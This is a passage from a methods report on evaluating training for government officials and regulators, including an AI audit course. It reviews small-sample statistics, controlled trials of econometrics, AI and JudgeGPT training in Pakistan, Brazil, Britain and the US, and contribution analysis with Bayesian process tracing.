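The Sydney trial shows how imprecise an estimate from so few institutions can be. Williamson and colleagues estimated that their programme multiplied the odds of staff using research to understand an issue by 2.32. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.49 to 11.06, so the data were compatible with anything from the odds halving to the odds rising elevenfold.

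### Five regulators against two

Suppose that by month 18, five of the 12 trained regulators and two of the 12 waiting ones have adopted the audit requirement. The rates are 42% and 17%, a gap of 25 points. The organisers will be tempted to announce that the course more than doubled adoption.

Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers, assumes that the course made no difference. Under that assumption, seven of the 24 regulators would have adopted the requirement whichever group they were in, and chance put five of them in the trained group. Random draws would split seven adopters at least this unevenly, in either direction, about 37% of the time. The two-sided p-value is therefore 0.37, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. The trained group would have needed eight adoptions, against two in the waiting group, to bring the p-value below that threshold. Counting officials instead of regulators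 would have changed the figures to ten out of 24 and four out of 24, and lowered the p-value to 0.11 without adding any evidence.

The organisers can't conclude that the course raised adoption or that it failed. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a fall of 11 percentage points to a rise of 54, so the result is consistent with both no effect and a very large one. J-PAL's *Essentials of Sample Size and Power* (2023) distinguishes absence of evidence from evidence of absence, and this result is absence of evidence. Even if the course raised adoption from 20% to 45%, a trial of this size would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in seven.

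J-PAL advises researchers against running a study that is too small, partly because somebody may use an inconclusive result to justify ending a good programme. The Trial Advice Panel has also advised British departments against trials that couldn't recruit enough people. This is good advice for an expensive trial, but organisers who already keep a decision log can draw lots for places at almost no extra cost. If they don't draw lots, they will probably admit the most eager regulators and learn less. They should state before the draw that one course can't settle the question, and publish the numbers whatever they are.

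Publishing the numbers lets others pool them. If three more courses produced the same figures, the total would be 20 of 48 trained regulators against eight of 48 still waiting for training, with a p-value of about 0.01. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would still take 21 courses of this size. Programmes that train regulators in many countries could reach that number together, provided they agreed to measure the same decision by the same deadline.

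The evaluator should compare trained regulators with those still waiting for training within each course, then average the differences. A new law in one country then affects both sides of that country's comparison, so it can't be mistaken for an effect of training. The organisers also have to agree in advance which courses to include, or those with disappointing results may be left out. The average could conceal that the course works only where regulators can demand firms' records. With 12 trained and 12 waiting regulators in each country, the evaluator could detect only very large differences between countries.

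### Two trials with government officials

A trial in Sri Lanka shows how hard it is to find enough officials, even for a study that doesn't try to count institutional decisions. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use in Sri Lanka's Economic Policymaking* (De Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a registered plan to give officials who draft or review policy documents access to an AI platform. The platform searches government documents and evaluation reports and cites its sources. The researchers first planned for 30 officials with access and 30 without, enough to detect an effect of 0.73 standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

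In August 2026 the researchers raised the number of officials to 47 in each group, which lowered the detectable effect to 0.58. Increasing the number of officials by more than half reduced the detectable effect by only a fifth. For an outcome measured in standard deviations, the formula simplifies to 2.8 × √(2/n), which gives almost exactly the same figures.

The researchers also planned at first to score policy documents for their use of research, the outcome closest to a decision, but the August version of the plan no longer lists it. The remaining outcomes are officials' attitudes, one survey question about their practice, and their use of the platform. Platform use can show whether officials took it up, but it is little help in comparing the groups if only one of them has access. Because the lottery is among individuals, officials with access may also pass on what they find to colleagues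 in the control group. A further 47 officials will receive training along with the platform, but they volunteered for it and are outside the lottery, so the randomised comparison will test the platform but not the training.

The other trial tested the Digital Excellence Programme, an online course for senior British civil servants with modules on data, digital services and AI. The consultancy ICF ran a pilot to find out whether a full randomised trial would be possible, and in *Helping the UK Civil Service with impact and evaluation insights* it describes the pilot as the first randomised trial of a Civil Service training course. The protocol by Barnard, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), *LMEP-funded Digital Excellence Programme Pilot Evaluation*, records that the team had wanted a sample large enough to measure the programme's effect but couldn't recruit one. The team set a minimum of 100 people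 instead and recruited 157, randomly assigning 78 to start immediately and 79 to wait.

ICF's *Summary Report of the Digital Excellence Programme Pilot Randomised Control Trial* reports that 71% of the officials assigned to training by lottery were satisfied with taking part in the trial, as were 58% of those who had to wait. ICF concluded that a full trial would probably be acceptable and feasible. However, it recruited all but one participant by emailing people who had recently finished a graduate scheme or were on fast-track promotion programmes, so the results may not apply to other senior officials.

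Measuring the outcome was harder. ICF found no existing test that suited the programme, so it wrote its own survey of attitudes and behaviour, which nobody had validated elsewhere. The trained group scored 153.9 on average and the control group 144.8, a statistically significant difference, but the groups did not differ significantly in self-reported productivity. All these outcomes are officials' descriptions of themselves, not decisions by departments.

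Many participants also never completed the final survey. The team had assumed that 10% would drop out, and planned to send reminders showing progress towards a 90% response rate. Only 73% responded, including 68 of the 79 people in the control group but just 47 of the 78 in the trained group. This imbalance matters more than the overall rate. If the 31 people missing from the trained group would have scored the same as the control group, the 9.1-point gap would shrink to about 5.5.

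The Evaluation Task Force got answers from 97% of its sample, partly because the trained group completed the survey in the room. That isn't possible for an online course, or for an outcome 18 months later, which is another reason to rely on the decision log.

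## What controlled studies have found about training and official decisions

The trials in Sri Lanka and Britain measured officials' attitudes and how they described their own work. A few other studies have compared trained and untrained officials on outcomes closer to a decision. Some measured choices in an exercise that the researchers set. Others measured requests for public money, policies that towns adopted, judges' rulings or the number of cases a court resolved.

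### Choosing a policy in an exercise

In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) tested whether officials choose different policies once they have learned to tell causes from correlations. The participants were about 200 Pakistani officials who had just entered the civil service through a competitive exam and were taking the standard programme for new entrants at a government academy. Their average age was under 27. The researchers call them deputy ministers, which makes them sound more senior than they were. A World Bank blog post about the study, *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?*, wrongly describes them as "definitely not at the beginning of their careers".

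In October 2020, each official chose between two books, an introduction to econometrics (statistical methods for estimating cause and effect) and a self-help book. A lottery then gave officials who chose econometrics a 60% chance of receiving it and those who chose self-help an 85% chance of receiving that, so the researchers could compare officials who had wanted the same book but received different ones. Both groups wrote two essays of about 1,500 words, one summarising the book and one applying it to their job, and later watched a lecture by one of the book's authors and discussed it. Because the control group, which received the self-help book, did the same amount of work, any difference between the groups should come from the content of the course and not from the attention officials received.

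The exercise took place six months after the lottery. Officials had to choose between deworming campaigns and computer labs for the schools of Kuchlak, a small town in Balochistan. Officials of similar rank actually faced that choice at the time. The researchers recommended the computer labs, so anyone who wanted to please them would have chosen labs. The researchers then showed everybody a summary of a randomised trial in which deworming had raised hourly earnings by 13% up to 20 years later, and asked them to choose again.

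Among officials trained in econometrics, the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The control group saw the same summary of the trial but hardly changed its beliefs. The trained officials who switched had expected deworming to raise earnings by less than 13%. The trial gave the others no new reason to prefer it.

*Training Policymakers in Econometrics* reports "essentially no attrition" among officials in one place and a loss of roughly 10% in another. The second figure appears to be right. Later slides with the same title (Mehmood, Chen and Naseer, 2023) give 190 participants out of 213, a loss of 11%, and the paper's analysis of the academy's exam results also covers only 190 people. This loss is too small to explain the result. Even if 11% of the trained group were missing and all of them would have switched from deworming to computer labs, the increase would still be about 25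 percentage points.

A more serious weakness is that the officials' choice had no consequences. Trained officials also said they would spend 300% more public money on a randomised trial than the comparison group, and about half as much of their own money on data that showed only a correlation, but nobody actually had to pay. The exercise also closely resembled the course, since it tested whether officials trusted a randomised trial after they had spent months learning to trust them.

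The academy's exams are better evidence of learning because the researchers didn't set them. Trained officials scored about 0.5 standard deviations higher in public policy and 0.8 higher in research methods, with no difference in teamwork. A sample of 200 is large enough to detect effects of that size. The researchers' claim that they could have detected an effect of 0.23 looks optimistic, because the formula in the previous section gives a smallest detectable effect of about 0.4 for two groups of 100.

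An Inter-American Development Bank course on biases in judgment had an effect of similar size. In *Debiasing policymakers*, Scartascini (2024) found that the trained group's answers were on average 0.6 standard deviations better than the control group's. These were also answers to researchers' questions, so they show that officials could reason better when asked to, but not whether they did so at work.

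Exercises like these cost little, and the organisers of the AI audit course could give one to officials at regulators that have had the training and at those still waiting for it. The organisers might describe a lender with a credit-scoring model, ask what the regulator should do, then provide new evidence and ask again. In at least one case, the evidence should favour something other than an audit, because otherwise officials could do well by repeating the course's recommendation.

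### Asking for public money

Mehmood, Naseer and Chen also looked at what the same officials did in their real jobs a year after the training. According to the 2023 slides, trained officials were twice as likely as the control group to recommend funding for a policy supported by a randomised trial, and they recommended amounts three times as large.

The trial's entry in a public registry, *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2022), describes the funding requests that officials send to Pakistan's Finance Ministry about a month before the federal budget. The researchers compared requests for deworming with requests for renovating schools and orphanages, on which they had given officials no evidence. Only the requests for deworming increased. If trained officials had simply become more ambitious or better at filling in forms, they would probably have asked for more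 renovation money too.

A funding request is closest to a draft on the decision log's grades of policy outcome, since an official can triple a request and the ministry can still refuse it. The results don't show how much money the ministry granted or whether any additional children received treatment.

The registration also came too late to be much of a safeguard. Researchers register a trial in advance so readers can check that they didn't pick the outcome after seeing the data. This entry dates from December 2022, but Mehmood (2022) had already reported the doubling and tripling in an abstract for a conference that June. Still, deworming was the obvious policy to follow up, since the May 2021 exercise had been about it.

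The researchers then began a second trial that comes closer to testing a real decision. They randomly assigned 230 Pakistani tax officers, who each head a tax unit, to training in econometrics or in an unrelated subject. They also randomised which evidence each officer received about reminder letters to taxpayers. Half got a one-page summary of a randomised trial in which reminders increased tax collection, and the other half got a summary of a correlational study with the same conclusion. The outcomes are the number of reminders sent and the amount of tax collected, both of which appear in official records.

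Chen and colleagues predicted that training would increase the use of reminders most among officers who had seen the randomised trial. That pattern would be good evidence that officers had learned to judge the quality of research rather than just followed the latest handout. The researchers had collected the data by January 2023 but had not analysed them. Mehmood's (2024) summary of the project mentions the extension to front-line officials but gives no result.

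In the trial most relevant to AI governance, researchers randomly assigned officials in Pakistan to AI workshops. The resulting paper, *AI Education as State Capacity*, found that the workshops made officials more willing to adopt AI and increased the funding they allocated to digitisation. A second random assignment exposed some officials to what the researchers call "AI fairness activism", which reduced both the officials' willingness to adopt AI and the funding they allocated.

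So officials spent more or less depending on what the course taught. This supports the objection that measuring decisions can amount to measuring lobbying. It is also unclear whether a sponsor should want spending to rise or fall. An official who cuts digitisation funding after hearing about unfair algorithms may have stopped a harmful project or delayed a harmless one, such as putting land records online. An evaluator of a governance course can't tell which from the total, and would want to know whether officials attached conditions to the money, such as requiring a bias test before the government paid for a system.

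The researchers originally registered a different plan for this trial in *Training Policymakers in AI* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2021). They planned to assign 300 officials to three groups of 100, with one attending a workshop on the benefits of AI, one attending a workshop on its harms, and one receiving no training. The workshops were scheduled for two days in November 2021. The researchers planned to measure officials' views on the benefits of AI for policy and "actual policy decisions" from government records.

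| | Registered in 2021 | Reported in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical content | A separate workshop on the harms of AI | Material on AI fairness, assigned by a further lottery |
| Decisions measured | "Actual policy decisions", with none named | Funding for digitisation |
| Effect on citizens | Not included | Citizens' ratings of officials' efforts |

The second row matters most because "actual policy decisions" could cover any line in an official's budget. The registration therefore doesn't show whether the researchers chose digitisation before they looked at the data. If they examined ten kinds of spending, one could easily have shown a difference by chance.

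The citizens' ratings are even weaker evidence because the researchers added them later. Citizens on an online platform rated officials' efforts higher if the officials had attended AI training, particularly in land disputes, and lower if the officials had been exposed to the fairness material. It isn't obvious how a short workshop on AI would improve the handling of land disputes. The result is worth testing again, but it shouldn't count as confirming a prediction.

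### Policies that took effect

*How Research Affects Policy* (Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested whether information changed the policies adopted in Brazil, working with 2,150 municipalities. In one of the experiments, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers, the same policy as in the tax officers' trial. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters.

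Of the trials described here, this one comes closest to what a sponsor of AI governance training wants to know. The researchers randomised municipalities, each of which decides for itself whether to send letters, and measured whether each one had adopted that policy. The sample was large enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, which a trial with 24 regulators would almost certainly miss.

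The main limitation is that reminder letters are unusually easy to adopt. They cost little, bring in money and need no new law, and a mayor can just tell the tax office to send them. An AI audit requirement imposes costs on firms that may object, and a regulator's lawyers may need months to draft it. The same briefing could have a much smaller effect on a policy like that.

The mayors also received a briefing rather than a course. The Pakistani results suggest that evidence has little effect on officials who haven't learned how to judge it, yet the Brazilian mayors acted on evidence without any training in econometrics. The difference may lie in how the researchers presented the evidence. The Pakistani officials read a few lines of text after a recommendation to choose the other policy, whereas the mayors heard about something they could use straight away. In any case, a course isn't always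 necessary to change a decision, so a sponsor should ask what one would add to a good briefing.

*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) shows that a two-week economics course can influence judges' decisions for years. Almost half of US federal judges attended the course in the last quarter of the twentieth century. Afterwards, they used more economic language in their opinions, ruled more conservatively in economic cases, decided against regulatory agencies more often and imposed longer criminal sentences. An earlier version of the study, cited by Mehmood and colleagues, estimated that economics training explained up to 30% of the judiciary's shift towards economic conservatism.

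These decisions were binding, and the researchers took them from court records. Judges chose to attend the course, and some may have done so because their views were already changing. The researchers compared attendees' rulings before and after the course with those of other judges. American courts assign cases largely at random, so judges who had attended shouldn't have received an unusual set of cases. This makes the study more convincing than an ordinary comparison of participants with everyone else, but less convincing than a trial that randomised attendance.

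The study is strong evidence that training can change what officials decide, including in directions that much of the public would oppose. It does not show whether the course improved justice, and a critic of regulation might welcome the same rulings against agencies that a consumer group might call damaging.

### More cases resolved after JudgeGPT training

The largest trial of a course studied judges' use of AI. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and cites the passages it uses. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half the country's total, to three groups.

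| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course | Use per judge after 40 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work | Nearly 60 logins, over 200 prompts |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general | About 20 logins, under 50 prompts |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general | None |

The targeted course was six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with assignments and a final project. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting, and learned to check the chatbot's sources. Two of the groups had the same tool but different courses, so the trial can separate the effect of training from the effect of access, which few studies of technology can do.

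Judges with targeted training sent JudgeGPT about four times as many prompts as judges with generic training, comparing both groups 40 weeks after they gained access. The researchers' estimates for the whole period imply a larger gap, with 212 prompts against 25. The 40-week comparison is fairer because most judges with targeted training got access in 2024, while those with generic training got it in early 2025, so the totals may partly reflect the extra months.

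The targeted course also led judges to request more help improving or summarising text and to ask fewer open-ended legal questions, which the course had warned were especially likely to produce invented answers. The researchers saw this in the chat records, so they did not have to rely on judges' memories. This is unusually direct evidence of transfer, because judges followed specific advice from the course in their work.

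The surveys are less informative, partly because only 1,070 of the 1,559 judges answered the later one. In the control group, 55% of judges said they often used generative AI, and the share in the targeted group was 13 percentage points higher. Before the trial, only about a quarter of judges were familiar with chatbots such as ChatGPT, so many evidently started using them without JudgeGPT. The control group therefore shows what happens without this tool and course, not without AI.

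The study's main result is that courts resolved more cases. Official statistics count cases by district, not by judge, so the researchers calculated the share of each district's judges who had received targeted training in the first round, in March and April 2024. They then compared how the number of resolved cases changed in districts with higher and lower shares. The median district, where about 20% of judges had been trained, resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year than a district where none had been, or 6.3% of the average of about 29,200.

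Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases did not rise, as they might have if judges had resolved more cases by deciding them carelessly. An AI model compared judgments from before and after the course and selected the later ones as better more often in the targeted group than in the control group, though this difference could be due to chance. It will take years to find out whether higher courts overturn more of the judgments.

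The evidence for the 6.3% is much weaker than the evidence for increased use, because the lottery selected judges, not districts. All the judges in the trial had volunteered. An update to the registration, *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), shows that about half of the first 980 volunteers won a place in the first round. A district where 40% of the judges volunteered could therefore expect about 20% of its judges to be trained, while a district without volunteers would have none. The share of a district's judges who were trained depends partly on luck and partly on how keen its judges were.

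Districts where many judges volunteered may have been getting faster anyway, for example because a new senior judge was pushing everyone to use technology and clear old cases. The researchers removed permanent differences between districts and controlled for the numbers of judges and vacancies. They also found no significant link between the share of trained judges and districts' characteristics before the trial. These checks are reassuring, but they can't rule out a change that happened at the same time as the training. It would be better to compare districts where the same share of judges volunteered but the lottery selected different numbers of them.

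The estimated effect is also large enough to warrant caution. If training a fifth of the judges increased a district's output by 6.3%, and their colleagues worked as before, each trained judge must have resolved about 32% more cases. Judges in the trial reported deciding an average of 115 cases a month, so that would be about 36 more a month, or over 400 in 2024. But judges with targeted training sent a little over 200 prompts each in their first 40 weeks. A chatbot used mainly to explain the law and polish text seems unlikely to save enough time to resolve two additional cases per prompt. The estimate probably includes the effects of something other than JudgeGPT, such as greater enthusiasm in certain districts or the second round of training in September and October 2024, which the researchers did not count in the share of judges trained.

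The estimate is also less certain than the main analysis suggests. There it was about 15 times its standard error, but when the researchers used the logarithm of the number of trained judges instead of their share, with all the controls, it was less than twice its standard error and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The researchers also had only one year of court statistics from after the training began.

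The trial's design also changed. The researchers started with 980 judges and planned to compare those trained first with those still waiting. When demand grew, they added 205 judges and held a second lottery in April 2024. The final trial has 1,559 judges and a control group that took the generic course. Mehmood and colleagues list these changes in an appendix and explain that they didn't have the court statistics when they registered the trial. The changes have practical reasons, but they mean the effect on resolved cases was not part of the original plan.

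Even if the 6.3% is accurate, it measures the benefit of using AI, not of governing it, because a court can get busier without adopting any rule about AI. The part of the trial closest to governance is the advice on checking sources and avoiding risky questions. If a judiciary made that advice a written policy for all its judges, that would be a policy outcome, but the trial did not test whether training makes this more likely.

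### Does narrow training work best?

These studies suggest that training changes decisions when the content is narrow and participants already have the power to act on it, though some of the studies fit this pattern better than others.

| Study | What participants learned | What they could do without anyone else's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Econometrics in Pakistan | General methods, plus a summary of one trial | Request money |
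| AI workshops in Pakistan | Benefits of AI, with or without fairness material | Allocate funds to digitisation |
| Mayors in Brazil | Research on one policy | Have the tax office send letters |
| Economics course for US judges | General economics | Rule on a case, alone or as one vote on a panel |
| JudgeGPT | How to use one tool | Use the tool in their own cases |

Only the JudgeGPT trial directly compared a narrow course with a broad one. The narrow course clearly led judges to use the tool more, but this is unsurprising because it taught them how to use it. None of these studies compared the effects of narrow and broad courses on a policy decision.

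The American judges are a clear counterexample, because they took a general course and then changed how they ruled on matters as different as regulation and criminal sentencing. The econometrics trial falls in between, because officials learned general methods but asked for more money only for the policy on which they had seen specific evidence. Officials may need something concrete to apply general training to. If so, an AI audit course that teaches principles should also give participants a draft procedure and evidence that such procedures have worked elsewhere.

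The second half of the lesson, about the power to act, fits every study, partly because of how researchers choose what to study. One person can produce many requests, rulings or prompts, so these are much easier to measure than a vote that a board takes once in three years. None of the studies tested participants who had to persuade somebody else, as the two inspectors in the AI audit course must do to win their board's vote, so there is nothing to compare these results with. The best support for this half of the lesson comes from weaker evidence, such as the World Bank's finding that learning often failed to change work where managers gave no support.

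The studies are also less independent than they look, because they share researchers. Mehmood worked on all three Pakistani projects, Chen on two of them and the American study, and Ash on the American study and the JudgeGPT trial. Only the Brazilian study involves none of the three. Working repeatedly with the same institutions can give researchers unusually good access to records, which is probably why these studies could measure real decisions. But a weakness in the team's methods, or an unusual response to training among Pakistani officials, would affect several results at once. Mehmood and colleagues called for replications before anyone applied the size of their effects elsewhere. The result of the tax officers' trial would be valuable for the same reason, even if it showed that training made no difference.

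Given the Brazilian result, organisers of the AI audit course could test whether a cheaper one-hour briefing for the head of supervision works as well as training two inspectors for five days. If several organisers pool their courses, they could draw lots to decide which regulators get the course and which get only the briefing, and give all of them the same draft procedure. If the regulators that got the briefing adopted the requirement just as often, the organisers could reach many more regulators with the same budget.

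## Tracing a decision back to the training

Few organisers will have enough regulators to randomly assign some to a course and others to a briefing. Many courses train officials from a single ministry or parliament, and the sponsor still wants to know whether the course contributed to the law that followed. To explain a single decision, an evaluator can list its possible causes, work out what evidence each would have left in files and people's memories, and then look for it.

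Contribution analysis is a way to organise the whole inquiry, and process tracing is a way to judge how strong each piece of evidence is. Neither needs a comparison group. Befani and Mayne combined the two in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (2014). Their stated aim was to increase confidence that a programme had an effect, not to measure the effect's size.

### Mayne's six steps at one regulator

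John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, introduced contribution analysis in 1999 to help managers get more out of data they already collected. *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026) recounts how he later developed it into an alternative to controlled trials for complex programmes. The example here is Regulator A, whose board adopted the audit requirement in month 13. The decision log had no record of a written or planned requirement when the course began.

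Mayne's first step is to choose a question specific enough to investigate. "Would Regulator A's board have adopted the audit requirement by month 18 without the course?" names a decision and a date, while "Did the course improve AI supervision?" is too broad. The evaluator also asks how sure the sponsor needs to be, since the sponsor needs less evidence to repeat a cheap course than to make it compulsory in 30 countries. The inquiry can stop here if five days of training for two people could not plausibly have influenced the board.

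In the second step, the evaluator takes the theory of change that the organisers wrote before the course and adds other possible causes of the decision. Regulator A's decision has four obvious possible causes.

| Rival cause | What it would probably have left behind | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| A new law on AI, in force from month 3 | A legal opinion that the regulator must act, and wording taken from the law | The legal department's files |
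| A scandal over a lender's faulty AI system in month 6 | An urgent board item within weeks, and a text that deals mainly with that fault | Board agendas, press statements |
| A consultant whom the ministry hired in month 7 | A report recommending audits, dated before the officials' first draft | The consultant's contract and drafts |
| A neighbouring country's regulator, which adopted audits in month 9 | Shared wording, or calls and visits between the two regulators | The neighbour's manual, travel records |

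Any of these could have worked together with the course, so finding one of them doesn't rule the course out.

Third, the evaluator collects the existing evidence: the log, the attendance list, the officials' test results and survey answers, and the board minutes. The evaluator also checks that both officials were in the room and that the course covered audit procedures, because trainers who run late sometimes drop sessions.

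The fourth step is to write down the story so far and look for its weaknesses. Suppose the minutes show that the board asked for options two weeks after the scandal, and that the two trained officials supplied a draft within a month. The story is weakest in the six months before the scandal. If the officials did nothing in that time, perhaps anybody at the regulator could have written the draft. Giel Ton, a researcher at the Institute of Development Studies in Britain, considers this step the key to the whole design. *CDI@10* (Ton, 2024) advises evaluators to concentrate on the links that a critical insider or a sceptical outsider would be most likely to challenge.

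The fifth step is to gather new evidence on those links. The evaluator might ask for the earliest saved version of the draft and interview the head of the legal department, who didn't attend the course. The sixth step is to rewrite the story, and the course's role in it may be much smaller than originally claimed. Perhaps the scandal put audits on the agenda, and the course only influenced the content of the requirement. If the evidence is still thin, the evaluator goes back to the fourth step.

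Befani and Mayne set four conditions for concluding that a programme contributed to a result. The theory of how the programme works has to be plausible, the organisers have to have delivered it as planned, the expected steps have to have happened, and the evaluator has to have accounted for other influences. A timetable and an attendance list can provide much of the evidence for the first two conditions, but most of the evaluator's work is in accounting for other influences.

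Mayne later borrowed a definition of "cause" from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. On this definition, a programme is a cause if it is a necessary part of a package of causes that together are enough to produce the result. The programme is not enough on its own, and other packages could produce the same result. At Regulator A, the package might be the scandal, a supportive director and the officials' draft, none of which would have been enough without the others. A different package, such as the new law and the consultant's report, could have led to the same requirement.

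So a course can contribute to a decision that would have happened without it. The board adopted the officials' draft, but if the consultant would have delivered an equally good one in month 14, the regulator would still have had its requirement by month 18 without the course. An evaluator should state whether the evidence shows only that the course contributed, or also that the decision would not have happened without it.

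### Evidence that must exist and evidence that would be surprising

Process tracing comes from political science, where researchers use it to explain single events. Before looking for a piece of evidence, the evaluator estimates how likely it is to turn up if the claim is true and if it is false. The evidence is strong when these two probabilities are far apart.

Some evidence must exist if the claim is true. Beach and Raimondo (2025), in *Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation*, call this "need to find" evidence, and other writers call looking for it a hoop test. If the course led to the requirement, at least one of the two trained officials must have played some part in it. If the files show that neither official worked on the text, spoke to anyone who did or attended a meeting about it, the claim is very unlikely to be true. Finding that they did work on it proves little, since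 a regulator would give the job to its AI specialists whether or not they had taken a course.

Other evidence is unlikely to exist unless the claim is true. Beach and Raimondo call this "love to find" evidence, and the older name is a "smoking gun". One example is an email in which the head of supervision, who had opposed audits, tells a colleague that the officials' exercise from the course changed her mind. Few people write such emails, so not finding one is only weak evidence against the claim.

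A few pieces of evidence pass both tests. If Regulator A keeps every version of every document, the version history must show the requirement starting with the trained officials, and would be unlikely to show this if the text had come from the consultant. Much of what evaluators collect, such as a general remark that the course was useful, passes neither test, and they call it "straw in the wind" evidence.

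Missing evidence counts against a claim only if the evaluator could have found that evidence had the claim been true. If a regulator deletes drafts after a year, the absence of older drafts doesn't show that the training had no effect. The evaluator should therefore find out which records are kept before deciding what a missing one means.

### Updating confidence with numbers

Evaluators can turn these judgments into a calculation with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

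confidence afterwards = (p × t) / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the confidence in the claim before looking for the evidence, t is the chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true, and f is the chance of finding it if the claim is false.

Itad (2018), a British evaluation consultancy, worked through a simple case, the claim that CDC, Britain's development finance institution, had made African forestry look less risky to other investors by investing first. With no evidence either way, the evaluators would start at 50% confidence. They would then check whether the other investors had previously put little money into forestry, which was very likely if the claim was true (0.95) but also fairly likely if it was false (0.6). Finding this would raise confidence only to 61%, whereas finding large earlier investments would lower it to 11%. Need-to-find evidence usually follows this pattern,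 with its absence lowering confidence more than its presence raises it.

For Regulator A, the evaluator tests the claim that the course was a material cause, meaning that without the course, the board would not have adopted the requirement by month 18. Because the law, the scandal and other rival explanations could also account for the decision, the evaluator starts by giving the claim a 30% probability.

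| Evidence, in the order found | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adopted text repeats a checklist taught only on the course | 0.5 | 0.05 | 81% |
| An official credits the course | 0.8 | 0.5 | 87% |
| A draft from before the course already has the requirement | 0.05 | 0.4 | 46% |

Finding the checklist raises the probability that the claim is true from 30% to (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.15 / 0.185, or 81%. The chance of finding it if the claim is false is 5% rather than zero, because an official might have pasted the checklist into a requirement the board was going to adopt anyway.

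The official's praise adds only six points. Befani and Mayne explain that testimony from people with an interest in a project is weak evidence because they might well praise the project even if it had failed. Itad considers a statement from a civil servant with no stake in the matter worth more than many interviews with staff and beneficiaries, but warns that civil servants who hope for more donor money may exaggerate too.

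Then the legal department finds an old draft. The log had recorded "nothing written or planned" because the manager who answered the organisers' call didn't know that a lawyer had already started. Such a draft is unlikely (0.05) if the board needed the course in order to act, and much more likely (0.4) if it was going to act anyway. Confidence in the claim therefore falls to 46%.

The order in which the evaluator finds the evidence doesn't affect the final figure. If the draft had been found first, confidence would have dropped to 5% and then risen to 46%. But stopping early can change the result a great deal. An evaluator who stopped after the second interview would have reported 87%. The evaluator should therefore list the searches in advance, including those most likely to weaken the claim, and complete them all.

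These percentages measure how sure the evaluator is that the course was needed, so a figure of 81% means fairly sure. They don't measure the course's share of the credit. Commissioners often ask for such a share, but *Contribution Analysis and Estimating the Size of Effects* (Ton, Mayne and colleagues, 2019) notes that most contribution analyses don't provide one.

The old draft also shows that the claim combined two questions: whether the course led the regulator to require audits, and whether it changed what inspectors must ask for. The draft is strong evidence that the regulator might have required audits without the course. But if the draft lacked the checklist, it hardly affects the claim that the course changed what inspectors must ask for. Itad split its own claim in a similar way, into whether CDC had reduced the perceived risk and whether it had been the main reason for the reduction.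 For Regulator A, the best-supported finding may be that the course improved a requirement the regulator was already preparing.

### Fixing the figures in advance and keeping the evidence independent

The figures are judgments, so an evaluator who chooses them after reading the manual can reach almost any answer. Suppose the chance of finding the checklist without the course's influence is 0.2, because participants had been emailing it to colleagues at other regulators. The first update then gives 52% instead of 81%. If the chance is 0.01, the update gives 96%. An evaluator who has already found the checklist and wants the course to have worked may judge 0.01 to be reasonable.

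Itad recommends asking people who know the case to challenge the figures, if possible before anyone collects the data. For the AI audit course, the evaluator could send the list of searches and figures to a sceptic at another regulator, then leave the agreed version with whoever holds the copy of the decision log. The evaluator must also count searches that find nothing. If the checklist were missing from the adopted text, the same figures would lower confidence from 30% to 18%.

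The calculation also treats each item of evidence as independent. Suppose ten people at Regulator A credit the course, and the evaluator enters each statement separately at 0.8 against 0.5. Those statements alone raise confidence from 30% to 98%. If all ten people heard the same story from the director at a staff meeting, their statements should count as one piece of evidence, which raises confidence only to 41%. Beach and Raimondo make the same point about two colleagues who may have harmonised their accounts, and would treat evidence as independent only when the evaluator can show that it is.

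Specialists disagree about whether to publish the numbers. In IIED's 2017 interview *Taking a more rigorous approach to evaluation*, the methodologist Barbara Befani argues that numbers make the whole process replicable. Beach and Raimondo advise against putting them in final reports unless the evaluator can quantify the probabilities meaningfully. They prefer a scale of phrases, such as "probably" for about 70% and "very probably" for about 80%. Another evaluator can repeat the arithmetic but may not share the judgments behind it, so 46% looks more exact than it is. A reasonable compromise is to use the phrase in the summary and print the figures in an annex, where a critic can change them and see how the result changes.

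### Starting from the change and working back

Outcome harvesting, which the evaluator Ricardo Wilson-Grau developed with colleagues, doesn't require a target. The evaluator collects changes that have already happened and works back to what the programme did. For each change, the evaluator records who changed what and when, why it matters, and how the programme may have contributed. People outside the programme who know about the change then confirm or dispute a selection of these records. The method suits programmes whose organisers couldn't have predicted the results, such as a fellowship whose alumni take jobs across government.

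Working backwards from a decision can also make an evaluator less partial. Laura Hopkins, who leads Itad's evaluations of policy and advocacy work, recommends asking what happened, what might have contributed to it, what lay behind those factors, and only then what part the programme played. *Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis* (Hopkins, 2021) gives the example of a country that increases its funding for an issue after a rival country has done so. The rival acted partly because it was about to host a political event on the issue, and a campaign group had published articles in favour of it hosting the event. The group appears only at the end of this chain, where its contribution looks much smaller than it would in the group's own annual report.

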